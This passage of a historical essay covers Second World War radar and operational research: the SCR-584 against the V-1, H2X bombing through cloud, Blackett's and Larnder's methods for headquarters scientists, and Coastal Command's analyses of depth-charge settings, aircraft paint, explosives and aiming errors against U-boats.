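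The proximity fuze dealt with a different error, the timing of the explosion. An ordinary anti-aircraft shell exploded after a fixed time, and at 400 metres a second a timing error of a tenth of a second moved the explosion by 40 metres. The new fuze contained a tiny radio set that detected a nearby aircraft and detonated the shell. It had to survive being fired from a gun, which pressed a part weighing an ounce or two against its support with the force of a ton.

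The Germans began launching V-1 flying bombs at London in June 1944. A V-1 flew straight at a steady speed, as gun directors assumed a target would, whereas a bomber pilot could turn. General Pyle, who commanded Britain's anti-aircraft guns, asked for every SCR-584 radar the Americans could spare. According to the Joint Board, some American batteries brought down a V-1 for every forty rounds they fired, and British batteries did most of the anti-aircraft work. On one Sunday in late August, 105 flying bombs crossed the coast towards London and three arrived. These are record figures from an account meant to celebrate radar, so they show the best performance, not the average.

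Accounts differ on what ended the V-1 attack on London. Vannevar Bush credited the proximity fuze in his 1968 foreword to Baxter's history. MIT Lincoln Laboratory credits microwave early-warning radar, another Rad Lab design, which tracked the bombs back to their launching sites and guided fighters towards them. The Joint Board credits the guns, fighters and balloons, and says that capturing the launching sites finally stopped the attack. The British had also moved their guns to the coast in July, which gave the crews a clear field of fire over the sea. Because all these changes came within a few weeks, nobody can assign an exact share to the SCR-584. The guns almost certainly needed the radar, the director and the fuze together, since each removed an error that would have made the other two ineffective.

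### The Sunday Soviets

The Bawdsey laboratory had meanwhile become the Telecommunications Research Establishment (TRE), still under A. P. Rowe, and in 1942 it settled at Malvern in the west of England. Rowe held open meetings in his office on Sundays, when senior officers could most easily leave their headquarters. His staff called these meetings the "Sunday Soviets". Air marshals, ministers and pilots fresh from operations sat down with scientists, some of them very junior, and anyone could criticise anything. The meetings had no power to place orders, but they let officers describe failures directly to the people who might fix them, and let young physicists learn immediately why an idea would not work in a cockpit.

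The exchange continued during the week. *Memoirs of a Boffin*, by a TRE scientist, describes how F. C. Williams's electronics group advised anyone who brought it a circuit problem.

At a Sunday Soviet in late October 1941, the group discussed how RAF bombers could hit targets that their crews could not see. TRE's scientists wondered whether a 10-centimetre night-fighter radar would show towns if they pointed it at the ground. No officer had drawn up a requirement for a ground-mapping radar, and the scientists could not yet promise that one would work. They already had a suitable set in an aircraft, so about a week later two of them flew over southern England and saw echoes from towns on the screen. Buildings send back strong echoes and open country weaker ones, while calm water reflects most of the waves away, so coastlines and rivers show up well. Further work on the idea led to H2S, a British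 bombing radar.

### Bombing through cloud

The American Eighth Air Force, which had begun bombing from England in 1942, planned to hit small targets by day with optical bombsights, but in its first winter cloud hid the ground on most days. The Rad Lab had already begun work on bombing radar. According to AirVectors, a website on the history of technology, the Rad Lab physicist George Valley had seen on a visit how little British anti-aircraft fire achieved, and decided that the best reply to the Germans was to bomb Germany. He left the gun-laying project to lead a group on navigation and bombing. He was right about British guns early in the war, but the gun-laying project later helped defeat the V-1.

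Valley's group worked at a wavelength of 3 centimetres, which made the beam less than a third as wide as that of a 10-centimetre set and the picture of the ground much sharper. In mid-June 1943 the Army Air Forces asked for such a radar, later known as H2X, in time for the winter. No factory could deliver by then, so the Rad Lab undertook to build twenty sets by hand, to equip twelve aircraft and provide spares, in what it called a "crash" programme. Twelve would be enough because American bombers flew in large formations and dropped their bombs together, so one radar aircraft could lead sixty others.

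The twelve B-17s reached England in early October, and two of the laboratory's staff came with them to keep the sets working. The crews wanted more practice over England, but the commanding general told them to practise over Germany, with sixty bombers following each aircraft. On 3 November nine of the radar aircraft led the force to the docks at Wilhelmshaven, which eight earlier raids in clear weather had missed. Cloud covered the target, but later photographs showed bombs clustered round the aiming point.

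The Eighth Air Force made more raids that November than in any earlier month. In December it dropped 24,000 tons of bombs, after staying on the ground the previous December. Over the two months, the weather was clear enough for optical aiming on only four raids. A dozen improvised H2X sets led nearly all the others, which allowed the force to fly through the winter.

*British Branch of the Radiation Laboratory*, an encyclopedia article that draws largely on Guerlac, puts the average error in radar bombing at about two miles. If bombs scatter around an aiming point in the usual bell-shaped pattern, about one in six would land within a mile of the target and fewer than one in a hundred within 1,000 feet. That is accurate enough to hit a city but not a factory. General James Doolittle, who took over the Eighth Air Force in January 1944, said he would sooner use a hundred aircraft for the work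 of ten than wait for a better radar.

The Joint Board admits that the good result at Wilhelmshaven was beginner's luck, and that it did harm as well as good. It silenced officers who wanted to abandon the radar, but it also convinced enthusiasts that H2X would soon rival the optical bombsight. This mistaken belief lasted because crews who bombed by radar could not see their results, and their cameras photographed cloud. The gun-radar team had learned whether its set worked from one flight and a roll of film, but H2X crews could finish a mission without knowing which part of the city they had hit.

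According to *The Oxford Experiment in H2X Radar Bombing*, the Eighth Air Force's operational research section already had methods for measuring optical bombing from strike photographs, and it found that radar bombing was poor. To find out why, its specialist, G. B. Price, had two combat crews make simulated attacks on two targets in Oxford. The crews faced no German guns or fighters over England, so the remaining errors would come from the radar and the way they used it.

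Some of the improvement came from changing the procedure. At first, crews had to decide early in the bomb run whether to aim by radar or by eye. Because optical aiming was more accurate, they often chose it and then found cloud over the target. The Eighth Air Force switched to starting every run by radar, while the bombardier kept his sight on the point the radar operator gave him so that he could take over if the clouds parted even briefly. Navigators also had to stop relying on the radar screen alone, since two areas can look alike on it. This kind of error led American crews to bomb Switzerland.

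### The British Branch and field service

Because the hand-built sets went into service without full testing, the people who had built them were often the only ones who could keep them running. In September 1943 DuBridge asked for a permanent branch of the laboratory in England, and the NDRC approved it on 1 October. The British Branch set up beside TRE at Malvern and spent about half its effort that winter on H2X. By July 1944 it had 99 people, including 78 from the Rad Lab and 11 from manufacturers, and in September it opened a base in Paris to stay close to the advancing air forces. The branch worked less closely with TRE than its founders had planned, because each laboratory was busy with its own work.

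The Branch relied on the laboratory at home. The two held a weekly teletype conference of one to three hours to go through faults and agree what to do, and officers in the Pentagon read the transcripts. Some equipment reached the front within a week of the request. The NDRC's summary estimates that each person in the field kept three to five people at home busy designing, building and shipping what that person asked for. For the Branch's 78 Rad Lab staff, that would mean roughly 230 to 390 people. Most of this traffic went outside the Army's normal channels, and the scientists caused confusion when they failed to keep the right officers informed.

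The most useful changes came from finding new uses for existing sets. The SCR-584 could locate an enemy aircraft accurately enough for a gun to hit it, so the Branch reasoned that it could also guide a friendly aircraft to a target its pilot could not see. On 25 June 1944 a controller counted down over the radio while Typhoon fighter-bombers dived on a target, and the first set for this purpose reached Normandy two weeks later. The Rad Lab had designed the 66-ton early-warning radar to detect German raids, but two of its scientists visited British control stations and concluded that the Americans should use it to direct their own fighters. The Eighth Air Force got one of the first hand-built sets and repeatedly refused to give it to other units, which is better evidence of the radar's value than the warm letters generals wrote about the scientists.

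Edward Bowles, the radar adviser to the Secretary of War, preferred sending individual specialists after surveying a problem to keeping a standing laboratory in the field. In September 1944 he said he expected the Branch's staff to understand the technical side of operations and little else. Louis Ridenour, a Rad Lab physicist who advised the air forces in Europe, later conceded part of the point, saying that technical people had tended to overrate gadgets and ignore how crews used them. In November John Trump, the Branch's director, also became the senior radar adviser at air force headquarters, which ended the rivalry between the Branch and the advisers.

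German scientists had far less contact with the people who used their radar. In April 1945 Trump questioned the captured leaders of radar development at Telefunken, a leading German electronics firm. They told him that it had been almost impossible for a scientist or engineer to go with a radar into a combat area. Trump had an interest in that answer, and Germany's radar programme had other troubles, but their account suggests that the American practice was a choice rather than what any country at war would do.

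### Training and delay

Users could improve a radar only if they could operate it, and the services ran short of people who could. Early in the war, the few radar scientists at the Naval Research Laboratory in Washington had to install sets in shipyards, teach sailors new from other jobs, and write the manuals while also developing the next radar. By the end of 1942 the Navy had nearly run out of experienced radio repairmen, and its school in Hawaii added a preliminary course for recruits who knew less. The first H2X sets came off factory lines in November 1943, but the first trained crews with factory-built equipment did not start reaching England until March 1944. In those four months the Army had to modify aircraft, correct early design faults, and train operators and mechanics. Meanwhile the original twelve aircraft, with tired operators and unreliable sets, led the Eighth Air Force through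 the worst of the winter.

Before the war, the Army's Signal Corps had prevented some of these problems by keeping a detachment of ordinary anti-aircraft soldiers at its radar laboratory for several years. The soldiers warned the engineers whenever a set was becoming too complicated for troops to use.

Close contact with users did much less to speed up radars that had to be developed from scratch. Eagle, a precision bombing radar that the staff planned in 1942, first saw combat over Japan in the last months of the war. Radar for aiming bombers' guns took a large effort, but the Allies had destroyed the German and Japanese air forces before it saw much use. In early 1944 the Navy asked for an airborne radar that could detect low-flying attackers, and the Rad Lab put more people on it than on any other project. By August 1945 one aircraft carrier had the equipment and a trained crew, and it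 was ready to sail when Japan surrendered.

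## Blackett's rules for scientists who advise commanders

In the autumn of 1940 Britain's anti-aircraft gunners had their first radar sets but got little benefit from them. According to the International Churchill Society (2022), their commander, General Sir Frederick Pile, admitted that the guns were doing badly, and A. V. Hill introduced him to Patrick Blackett, Hill's old colleague on the Tizard committee. Blackett was a nuclear physicist who had been a naval gunnery officer in the First World War. INFORMS's *Patrick M. S. Blackett* says that the committee's support for field research on radar had strongly impressed him. He set up a research group for Pile that September. Over the next three years Blackett, and then Harold Larnder of the Stanmore section, wrote down how scientists in a headquarters should work.

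### Rounds per aircraft

The radar laboratories had taken most of the available physicists, so Blackett recruited widely. The Naval Submarine League lists a physiologist, an astronomer and a mathematician beside the physicists, and the group became known as "Blackett's circus". One of its first problems was that the gun-laying radar gave rough, jumpy positions, while the computers that aimed the guns were designed for the precise data of a man following the aircraft by eye. Averaging four independent readings halves the error, but collecting them takes time, and if the bomber turns meanwhile, the average reflects a course it has already left. The group had to work out how much smoothing was worth the delay. It also studied where to put the guns and how closely to group them.

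Scientists also lived on the gun sites. Pile's despatch in The London Gazette (1947) describes a school at Petersham, near London, that trained officers and civilian scientists on the radar and then sent them to help the artillery officers. Many came straight from university.

The usual measure of the guns' performance was the number of rounds fired per aircraft shot down. The Naval Submarine League says the group's work cut this number from 20,000 to 4,000. Spartacus Educational's *Anti-Aircraft Weapons* gives a steeper fall, from 30,000 in September 1940 to 11,000 in October and 4,000 by January 1941, and attributes it to the crews' experience and the radar chain.

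The September figure of 30,000 rounds per aircraft rests on only about nine aircraft, since the guns fired 260,000 heavy rounds that month. Chance alone could easily have made it six or twelve aircraft, which would have changed the figure to 43,000 or 22,000. But matching October's figure would have taken about 24 aircraft, too many to put down to luck, so the improvement was real. It is unclear how much of it Blackett's group caused. The group was only weeks old when the largest drop in rounds per aircraft came. Pile recorded in his despatch that 70,000 recruits had their first anti-aircraft training on gun sites in the battle's first three months, most of them in constant action, and such crews would have improved with or without scientists. Sholto Douglas, who had taken over Fighter Command, wrote in his despatch in The London Gazette that the guns' night shooting improved quickly early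 in 1941, as radar equipment began to arrive in quantity. The scientists probably helped the crews use the radar sooner and better, but nobody kept a group of batteries without them for comparison.

The measure also leaves out part of the guns' job. In *Defence of Britain*, a newspaper report from January 1941, an unnamed army authority pointed out that guns succeed when they drive a bomber away from its target, even if it flies home.

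The analysts found a second weakness when they compared batteries. According to EE World, coastal batteries seemed about twice as good as inland ones. When an inland battery claimed an aircraft, someone could look for the wreck and reject the claim if there was none, but nobody could search the sea to check the coastal claims. The coastal crews need not have been any less honest than the inland crews. If the two groups of batteries were equally good, about half of the coastal claims were false.

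A wreck is ground truth, meaning an outcome that people can check independently of anyone's opinion. Without wrecks to check against, another year of coastal claims would have made the false difference look more certain. If the command had trusted the figures, it might have copied the coastal batteries' methods for no gain.

### What Blackett told the Admiralty

In March 1941 Blackett became scientific adviser to the commander of Coastal Command, which hunted submarines and protected shipping. On 16 September he explained his work to senior staff at the Admiralty. The notes of that talk became *Scientists at the Operational Level* (1941), which the Air Ministry's history reprints. According to the Royal Society's catalogue of his papers, the notes won him the post of chief adviser on operational research at the Admiralty from 10 December.

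Blackett argued that nobody would analyse operations unless scientists did it in or near operations rooms. The work required signals, track charts, combat reports and weather records, which all collected there. For secrecy, the services generally could not send them to the technical establishments that designed equipment.

Officers could have done this work themselves, but Blackett gives two reasons why they mostly did not. The ablest officers were busy in executive posts, and many problems depended on probability and the theory of errors, in which officers generally had no training. In a typical study, scientists took the records of, say, six months of air attacks on submarines, related the results numerically to what the weapons could do, and then looked for better tactics. Blackett thought even the first step was very valuable, because operational staffs often did not know what their forces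 were achieving.

Blackett admitted that the scientist very often finds the common-sense view correct and merely adds numbers to it. The numbers still helped when two officers disagreed, because the scientist could sometimes show how much better one method was in January and how much worse it was in June. This kind of thinking, he wrote, would help the services avoid "running the war by gusts of emotion".

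Blackett also regarded the first few months of a new device's service as an extension of its development trials, because in wartime the services issued equipment almost untested. The operational research section could pass information among the staff, the designers and the unit that had tested the device. Unlike a designer, it could also ask the controllers to arrange some operations to settle a doubtful point. For example, two ways of sweeping the sea for submarines could be compared by calculation and then by flying both, perhaps for a long time. This requires a commander to accept some operations that he does not think are the best choice at the time, and Blackett does not say how often commanders agreed.

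The last task Blackett set for the section concerned requests for new equipment. A command sent its request to a ministry, which passed it to an establishment. Blackett described the ministry's department as part filter room, part specialist office and part post office. Only the command and its stations knew the operational facts, and only the establishment knew what was technically possible, so a request sent this way could easily match neither the need nor what designers could build. Scientists in the headquarters could explain each side to the other. Blackett added that designers and fighting units should keep talking directly. The Rad Lab, starting from the designers' side, came to much the same view.

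To do all this, the section had to be an integral part of the command. The secrecy argument depends on the rules of the time, and another organisation could remove it by letting outsiders see the records. The argument about experiments and equipment requests is harder to overcome, because somebody has to be present when officers make those decisions.

### Two successes against four

In his note, Blackett uses a problem to show what he means by scientific judgement. A technical department calculates that weapon A is 50 per cent more effective than weapon B, but over some period of real operations A scores two successes and B scores four. He asks whether this proves that B is the better weapon.

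Blackett uses Poisson's distribution to calculate how much such counts vary by chance. If a weapon scores *m* successes on average in a given time, and each success is independent of the others, the chance of exactly *x* successes is e^(−*m*)*m*^*x*/*x*!. With an average of three, the chance of none is about 5 per cent, and the chance of two or fewer is 42 per cent. Small counts can therefore vary a great deal even when the average has not changed.

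To compare the weapons, suppose first that the squadrons used them equally often. If the department is right, A scores three times for every two by B, so each of the six successes had a 60 per cent chance of being A's. The chance that A got two or fewer of the six is the sum of three cases:

- none: 0.4⁶ = 0.004
- one: 6 × 0.6 × 0.4⁵ = 0.037
- two: 15 × 0.6² × 0.4⁴ = 0.138

That comes to about 18 per cent. If the weapons are equally good, each success is equally likely to be A's or B's, and the same sum gives 22/64, or 34 per cent. If B is really 50 per cent better than A, it gives 54 per cent.

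So a result at least this bad for A would turn up in nearly one period in five even if the department's calculation were perfect, and it is only weak evidence against the calculation. A score of exactly two to four is 1.7 times as likely if the weapons are equal as if A is better, and 2.25 times as likely if B is better by the same margin. An officer who had good reason to trust the calculation should trust it only a little less. Ten times as much evidence in the same proportion, 20 successes against 40, would count strongly against the calculation. The chance of A doing so badly would then be under one in 10,000 if the department were right, and under 1 per cent if the weapons were equal.

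The assumption that the two weapons were used equally often matters as much as the arithmetic. If squadrons had used B twice as often as A, equally effective weapons should produce two successes for A and four for B. Blackett's statement of the problem does not give the number of attacks, but an operations room could supply it. The formula also counts every recorded success as real, so it does not protect against false claims like those the coastal batteries made.

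### Small changes to existing practice

Blackett's second paper, *Notes on the Methodology of Operational Research* (1943), explains what to do when a problem has too many variables for a full theory. INFORMS notes that he reprinted both wartime papers in 1948 and again in *Studies of War* (1962). A military operation has some yield, *Y*, such as submarines sunk per month. The yield depends on the number of aircraft, their speed, the crews' training, the enemy's habits and much else, *X*₁, *X*₂ and so on. Nobody can write down the whole function. But the operation is already running, so its present yield is known, and the useful question is how far *Y* would move if one of the variables changed a little. For small changes,

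Δ*Y* ≈ (∂*Y*/∂*X*₁)Δ*X*₁ + (∂*Y*/∂*X*₂)Δ*X*₂ + …

Each ∂*Y*/∂*X* is the change in yield per unit of change in one variable while the others stay the same. The scientist can estimate it from past operations in which that variable happened to vary, or from theory, and ideally does both and compares the results. The commander then has a list of possible changes and their likely effects on yield, and can choose the one that gains the most for the effort required.

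For example, EE World reports that Blackett's work on the gun sites round London favoured fewer and larger sites. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 120 guns stand on 30 sites of four, that there are radar sets for only 15 sites, and that a gun with radar brings down five times as many aircraft as a gun without. If a gun without radar has a yield of one, the present layout yields 60 × 5 + 60 × 1 = 360. Moving all the guns to the 15 sites with radar, eight to a site, would raise the yield to 120 × 5 = 600, two-thirds more, with no new equipment. Pile would need 240 more guns without radar to gain as much. An analyst would have to subtract something from this gain because 15 sites leave more gaps than 30, and because many of the heavy guns were of a static type that was hard to move, as Pile complained in his despatch.

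The method suited a war because it gave answers within weeks and used weapons the forces already had. Physics Today's *Blackett Physics, War, and Politics in the Twentieth Century*, a review of a biography, says that Blackett often thought operational research a better way to make weapons more effective than research and development. But the method is reliable only for small changes to current practice. An analyst who had studied every small change to a 1.5-metre radar in 1940 would not have learned what a 10-centimetre one could do. Nor can it decide which yield to maximise. If the guns were meant to keep bombers away from London as well as destroy them, the layout that shot down the most aircraft might be the wrong one.

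### The court jester's privilege

Blackett wanted the section's reports to circulate widely, down to the aircrews, except where they had to be kept secret. Larnder, who by then worked at Coastal Command, was more guarded in a paper of 9 June 1943, which the Air Ministry's history also reprints. He wrote that a section's absolute duty is to serve its command, and that the commander-in-chief decides what it studies.

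Much of Blackett's paper is practical advice on getting findings accepted. A scientist who recommends action in a report should estimate the return, and should state in the summary how reliable the findings are so that a busy reader can judge them early. The scientist should consult officers at the start of an investigation and again while drafting, because they know things the scientist does not. Before a report goes to the commander, every branch it concerns should attach comments. The branches will have little to add if the scientist has consulted them properly.

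The scientist could be blunt in a draft meant only for the command. Larnder compared the section to a court jester, who could say things to the king that would be insulting from anyone else. He called this a very great privilege, which sections should use occasionally and never abuse.

The privilege applied only inside the headquarters. To send a report outside, the section needed permission from the commander (or, in his absence, his senior air staff officer) and, except by special leave, a covering letter from the air staff. Larnder thought this reasonable, since the letter gave a report more weight. If the letter did not support the findings, he argued, the section had failed to convince its own command. He gave the hypothetical example of an investigation that found the best way to use some piece of equipment and also found that the command had consistently used it poorly. He thought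 the section should share the first finding with other commands, but rewrite the report so that no outside reader could work out the second.

This bargain makes officers more likely to open their files, without which there is nothing to analyse, because they know their mistakes will stay within the command. It also keeps those mistakes from other commands, a drawback that Larnder does not discuss. Another command with the same equipment may well be making the same mistake, and "we did this wrong for a year" is a stronger warning than a list of best practice. The Air Ministry's Operational Research Centre distributed reports between sections, but it could not make up for this because it had no authority over the sections and had to respect a commander's limits on circulation. Anyone who judges the commands from the reports they released will think them better run than they were.

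### The move to Garston

Fighter Command accidentally tested Blackett's central rule in 1943, when its operational research section briefly moved from Stanmore to Garston, near Watford, a few miles away. According to the Air Ministry's history, the section's work "soon fell below standard" because it was cut off from the operations and intelligence branches. The section later returned to headquarters.

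The section had other troubles besides distance. It had let routine statistics pile up, then diluted its scientific staff by taking on more people to handle them. Several of its founders had also left, including Larnder for Coastal Command and E. C. Williams for North Africa. Any of these could have lowered the standard of the work, and the history offers no measure of the decline. Its account is, however, consistent with what happened elsewhere. Coastal Command once chose to develop a 600-pound bomb at a meeting its scientists did not attend, which was almost certainly a mistake, according to the history. Sir Arthur Harris, who led Bomber Command, wrote that scientists who came for short periods could never do as well as those who shared the command's life.

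Timing also mattered. The section at the RAF's Middle East headquarters reached full strength only after the Battle of El Alamein. The critical period for air operations in the desert had passed by then, so being inside the headquarters did the section little good.

The American record suggests that a section did not have to belong to a single command. The US Navy's anti-submarine research group specialised in one problem and also served the Army Air Forces, whose airmen, according to the Air Ministry's history, cooperated with it at least as well as the sailors did. In Britain, Blackett's rule tied each section closely to its own commander, which left nobody to take up problems that every command shared, such as how to plan maintenance so that more aircraft could fly. Officials had begun to notice the gap by the middle of 1943. Tizard compared the whole British scientific effort to a healthy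 body with no head to control it. Sir Edward Appleton, who reviewed the government's research projects late in the war, also found that no agency adjusted research priorities to current strategy.

Every section that did its job well drifted into statistics, because staff officers came to rely on its figures and asked for more. Bomber Command's section handed the work to a small subsection with punched-card machines, and Coastal Command set up separate statistical sections. The scientists also spent time writing training manuals and instructing crews in new equipment. According to the history, the RAF's own staff could eventually have taken over this teaching.

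### Rank, uniform and impartiality

The RAF never settled the status of its scientists. At home the head of a section usually ranked with a wing commander, which made him junior to the heads of the staff branches he advised. To compensate, he was also the commander's scientific adviser and could see him whenever he needed to. Most of the scientists still wanted ranks equal to those of the officers they dealt with, and late in the war the RAF raised the heads of sections by one grade.

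Civilian status caused more argument. Many believed it kept the scientists impartial, but the head of Fighter Command's section disagreed. He said senior officers would usually listen to an expert who knew his job, and putting the scientists into the service would solve endless problems over pay, transport and compensation for injuries. Overseas, the scientists did wear uniform, with honorary commissions, because it helped them move about near the front and might protect them if they were captured. One section head in the Mediterranean thought the uniform gave no such protection and made it harder to talk to ordinary airmen as equals. This matters because researchers need to hear what really went wrong on a flight.

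Some of the scientists' impartiality came from length of service, though both sides assumed it came from their position. Staff officers rarely stayed at a command's headquarters for more than a year. B. G. Dickins, who had worked on the Biggin Hill trials, advised Harris throughout his time at Bomber Command, and several of Coastal Command's scientists worked on the submarine problem for years. They remembered what the command had already tried. Some section heads worried that people would grow stale, but according to the history, the work of several who stayed improved.

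Not every officer accepted that the scientists were impartial. Air Vice-Marshal Donald Bennett, who led the Pathfinder force that marked targets for the bombers, wrote that scientists tended to start with preconceived ideas and set out to prove them, right or wrong. The history treats this as a minority view and cites several commanders who wanted to keep the sections in peacetime. Larnder's procedures did not fully resolve Bennett's objection, since a staff branch could comment on a report without being able to check its calculations. The main safeguard was that the scientists rarely, if ever, did more than advise. An officer who distrusted a report could ignore it, and was then responsible for the result.

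## Coastal Command's studies of aircraft attacks on submarines

German submarines of the Second World War, or U-boats, had to spend much of their time on the surface because their diesel engines needed air. Under water they ran on batteries. Walton, in a survey of British research against the U-boats, puts the range of a 500-ton boat on one charge at 28 miles at 6 knots, or 65 miles at 4 knots. Convoys sailed at 7 or 9 knots, so a submerged boat could not keep up with one. Aircraft could therefore hope to find U-boats on the surface, chasing ships or recharging, but a boat dived as soon as its lookouts saw an aircraft. According to Colin Baxter, a historian of wartime explosives, an aircrew typically got one attack in 500 hours of flying.

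In 1941 the lethality of Coastal Command's aircraft attacks on submarines, the share that destroyed the target, was 2 or 3 per cent even when the crews could see the boat. Blackett, who had joined the command in March, set up an operational research section there that summer. It never had more than about 25 members. One of the first was E. J. Williams, a physicist from the Royal Aircraft Establishment (not the E. C. Williams who had studied filtering at Bawdsey). He investigated why aircraft sank so few U-boats.

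### The 25-foot setting

The main weapon was the depth charge, which exploded at a set depth without having to touch the submarine. An aircraft dropped several in a line, called a stick. Crews set them for 100 to 150 feet because they expected the U-boat to have dived by the time the charges went off. In the 215 attacks Williams studied, aircraft had certainly sunk two boats, probably sunk another 2.5 per cent of their targets and damaged about 15 per cent.

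Williams then sorted the attacks by how long the U-boat had been out of sight. In about 40 per cent of them, the boat was still visible when the charges fell or had disappeared less than 15 seconds earlier. A 250-pound charge could sink a boat only if it exploded within about 15 to 20 feet of the hull, so a charge set to explode at 100 feet could not sink any of these boats.

The geometry can be checked with figures from *Attacks by Aircraft*, a chapter by US Navy analysts. The centre of a surfaced U-boat's hull was about 6½ feet down, and 15 seconds after the boat disappeared it was at most about 40 feet down. The hull was about 15 feet across, so a charge with a lethal radius of 20 feet had to explode within about 28 feet of the centre. A charge exploding at 100 feet would be at least 93 feet from the centre of the surfaced boat and 60 feet from that of the diving one. A charge exploding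 at 25 feet would be within 19 feet of the centre in both cases, if it fell in the right place.

Setting the charges to explode deep sacrificed attacks on easy targets to improve attacks on hard ones. A submerged boat could turn and change speed, and after a minute it might be anywhere in an area of about 270,000 square feet. A stick of four American charges covered about 30,000 square feet, so even with perfect aim and the right depth it had one chance in nine. Williams estimated that a visible or newly dived boat was potentially about ten times as good a target as one that had been submerged longer. If so, the 40 per cent of attacks made on such boats offered nearly nine-tenths of all the possible kills (400 out of every 460).

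A paper of December 1939 had already drawn attention to shallow targets, and according to the Air Ministry's history the command's own staff knew that surfaced boats mattered most. Williams quantified the benefit of changing the attack, predicting that a 25-foot setting, with the charges closer together, would raise kills from 1 or 2 per cent of attacks to between 10 and 20 per cent.

The Admiralty's anti-submarine committee accepted the report in the summer of 1941, and Colin Baxter writes that the command set its depth charges to 50 feet as a first step. It could not set them to 25 feet until July 1942, because no pistol (the device that fires the charge) worked at that depth before then. Blackett wrote after the war that the command had "only turned a depth-setting adjuster" from one mark to the other, but this leaves out the year it took to get the new pistol.

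American attacks give some evidence that the shallow setting itself improved results. In the second half of 1942, American aircraft made 39 attacks with charges set for 50 feet and sank or damaged the U-boat in only one (3 per cent). The rate for all 167 attacks in that period was 11 per cent. If the setting made no difference, a result this poor in 39 attacks would occur about one time in twenty. However, the squadrons that still used 50 feet may also have been less experienced.

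American depth charges set for 25 feet exploded at about 40 feet on average, while British ones exploded close to the intended depth. British attacks achieved between 73 and 98 per cent of the kills that theory predicted for the number of charges dropped, and American attacks achieved between 47 and 65 per cent.

### White aircraft

A depth charge set to explode at shallow depth helped only if the aircraft arrived while the U-boat was still near the surface. The section examined every sighting up to May 1941 and found that nearly 40 per cent of the U-boats were already diving when the aircrew first saw them. Another 20 per cent showed only a periscope. So at least 60 per cent had seen the aircraft first, and others must have dived without the aircrew ever seeing them. Better lookouts would bring more sightings but few extra attacks unless the aircraft were also harder for the Germans to see.

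Many of Coastal Command's aircraft had come from Bomber Command, which painted them black to hide them from searchlights. A black aircraft stood out by day against the pale, overcast sky over the Atlantic. HistoryNet credits Blackett with discovering this after weeks of probing, but airmen had noticed it too. In the spring of 1941, one of Coastal Command's groups asked to paint its bombers light blue underneath. The section encouraged experiments with lighter paint, and by the end of the year aircraft on sea patrols had white undersides and sides.

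Even a perfect white paint would leave an aircraft's underside looking dark against the sky, because the underside gets only the light reflected by the sea, which is about a twentieth as bright as the sky. On that figure, white paint would reduce the contrast between underside and sky by only about 5 per cent. The sides catch light directly from the sky, so painting them may have helped more.

Accounts of the gain from painting aircraft white give figures of 20, 30 and 40 per cent, which measure different things. Lancaster University's pages on the section, which follow the book by its later head, C. H. Waddington, report trials in which a white aircraft got about 20 per cent closer to a U-boat before the lookouts saw it. The same trials suggested that white aircraft would sight 40 per cent more U-boats before they submerged. A blog post, *operations research* (2019), gives 30 per cent as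 the expected increase in submarines attacked and sunk for the same number of sightings. Walton gives the 20 per cent as a gain in detecting unsubmerged boats, which is probably a misreading of the gain in distance.

Only the 20 per cent figure comes close to being a direct measurement, and the conditions for the trials were very poor. The Air Ministry's history gives no percentages. White paint almost certainly helped and cost very little, but nobody measured how many more U-boats aircraft sank because of it.

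### A stronger explosive or a bigger bomb

The section also wanted a more powerful explosive in depth charges. If crews cannot be sure of a submarine's position in any direction, their chance of catching it within the lethal distance grows with the cube of that distance, so a radius 20 per cent longer would raise lethality by about 75 per cent. Torpex, a mixture of the explosive RDX with TNT and aluminium powder, was expected to give roughly that improvement. Air Marshal Sir Philip Joubert, who took over Coastal Command in June 1941, asked the Air Ministry for RDX in September but was offered a weaker explosive because Bomber Command wanted the RDX for its own bombs.

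Blackett, by then at the Admiralty, told Joubert that the official reply was misleading. He suspected its author of playing down Torpex, perhaps unconsciously, to protect the supply for the RAF's "big and beautiful bombs". The Navy found enough Torpex for about 260 charges a month, which only matched Coastal Command's use. The first Torpex charges arrived in April 1942, and supply became plentiful only after the Navy won 210 of the 260 tons of RDX that Britain produced each month.

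The early results disappointed Joubert, who had expected lethality of at least 20 per cent. It rose to about 6 per cent and was still only 7 per cent at the end of 1942. He concluded that the charge was too weak. He also heard that an RAF aircraft had accidentally attacked a British submarine, HMS *Talisman*, and that the submarine had sailed on undisturbed. A naval officer, Captain Clarke, corrected him, explaining that *Talisman* had been 47 feet down, that the charges had fallen across its stern, and that the repairs needed at least two weeks.

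Joubert and the Air Staff wanted a much larger bomb, which became the 600-pound anti-submarine bomb. The scientists wanted more small charges, but none of them attended the meeting that approved the larger bomb. They reasoned from the same cube law that doubling the explosive in one charge lengthens its lethal radius by about 26 per cent, while adding a second charge of the original size doubles the area covered. The American analysts later compared 350-pound and 650-pound bombs for the same total load and found the smaller ones markedly better.

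Coastal Command used the big bomb in only 28 attacks during the war, compared with 1,170 using Torpex charges, and sank one U-boat with it in 1943. The command had some reason to keep the bomb in reserve, because crews could drop it from high up. In July and August 1943, U-boats fought back from the surface and shot down about 11 per cent of the aircraft that attacked them. If those losses had grown, the command might have had to bomb from higher. Sir John Slessor, who had replaced Joubert in February, kept his crews attacking from low altitude, and their results improved.

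### Where the charges fell

The argument about explosives depended on the belief that crews aimed accurately. Crews reported that their sticks fell within about 20 yards of the right point along the aircraft's track and 10 yards to either side, and the Air Staff thought this reasonable. If they were right, the many failures had to be due to a weak charge. The section thought that crews aimed worse in the excitement of a real attack than they realised, but it had no measurements until aircraft began to carry cameras.

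The best camera was a fixed one with a mirror that turned its view to the horizon. Even so, in the summer of 1943 only about a quarter of attacks produced photographs the scientists could measure. They worked out the scale from visible features such as the U-boat itself or the height of the explosion plumes. The average error along the track was 50 to 60 yards, nearly three times what the crews believed.

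The photographs also showed that the middle of the average stick of charges landed about 60 yards ahead of the conning tower. Because training had stressed aiming ahead to allow for the U-boat's movement while the charges fell, crews allowed far too much. After the command corrected this, the scientists found that crews tended to drop late and overshoot. This error was worse in Liberators and Catalinas, whose pilots lost sight of the U-boat under the nose before release.

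The section used the aiming errors to calculate how far apart the charges in a stick should be. In March 1943 Coastal Command accepted its recommendation to increase the spacing from 36 to 100 feet, which the section expected to raise kills from 19 to 26 per cent of attacks. This reversed Williams's advice to put the charges closer together, which had assumed better aim.

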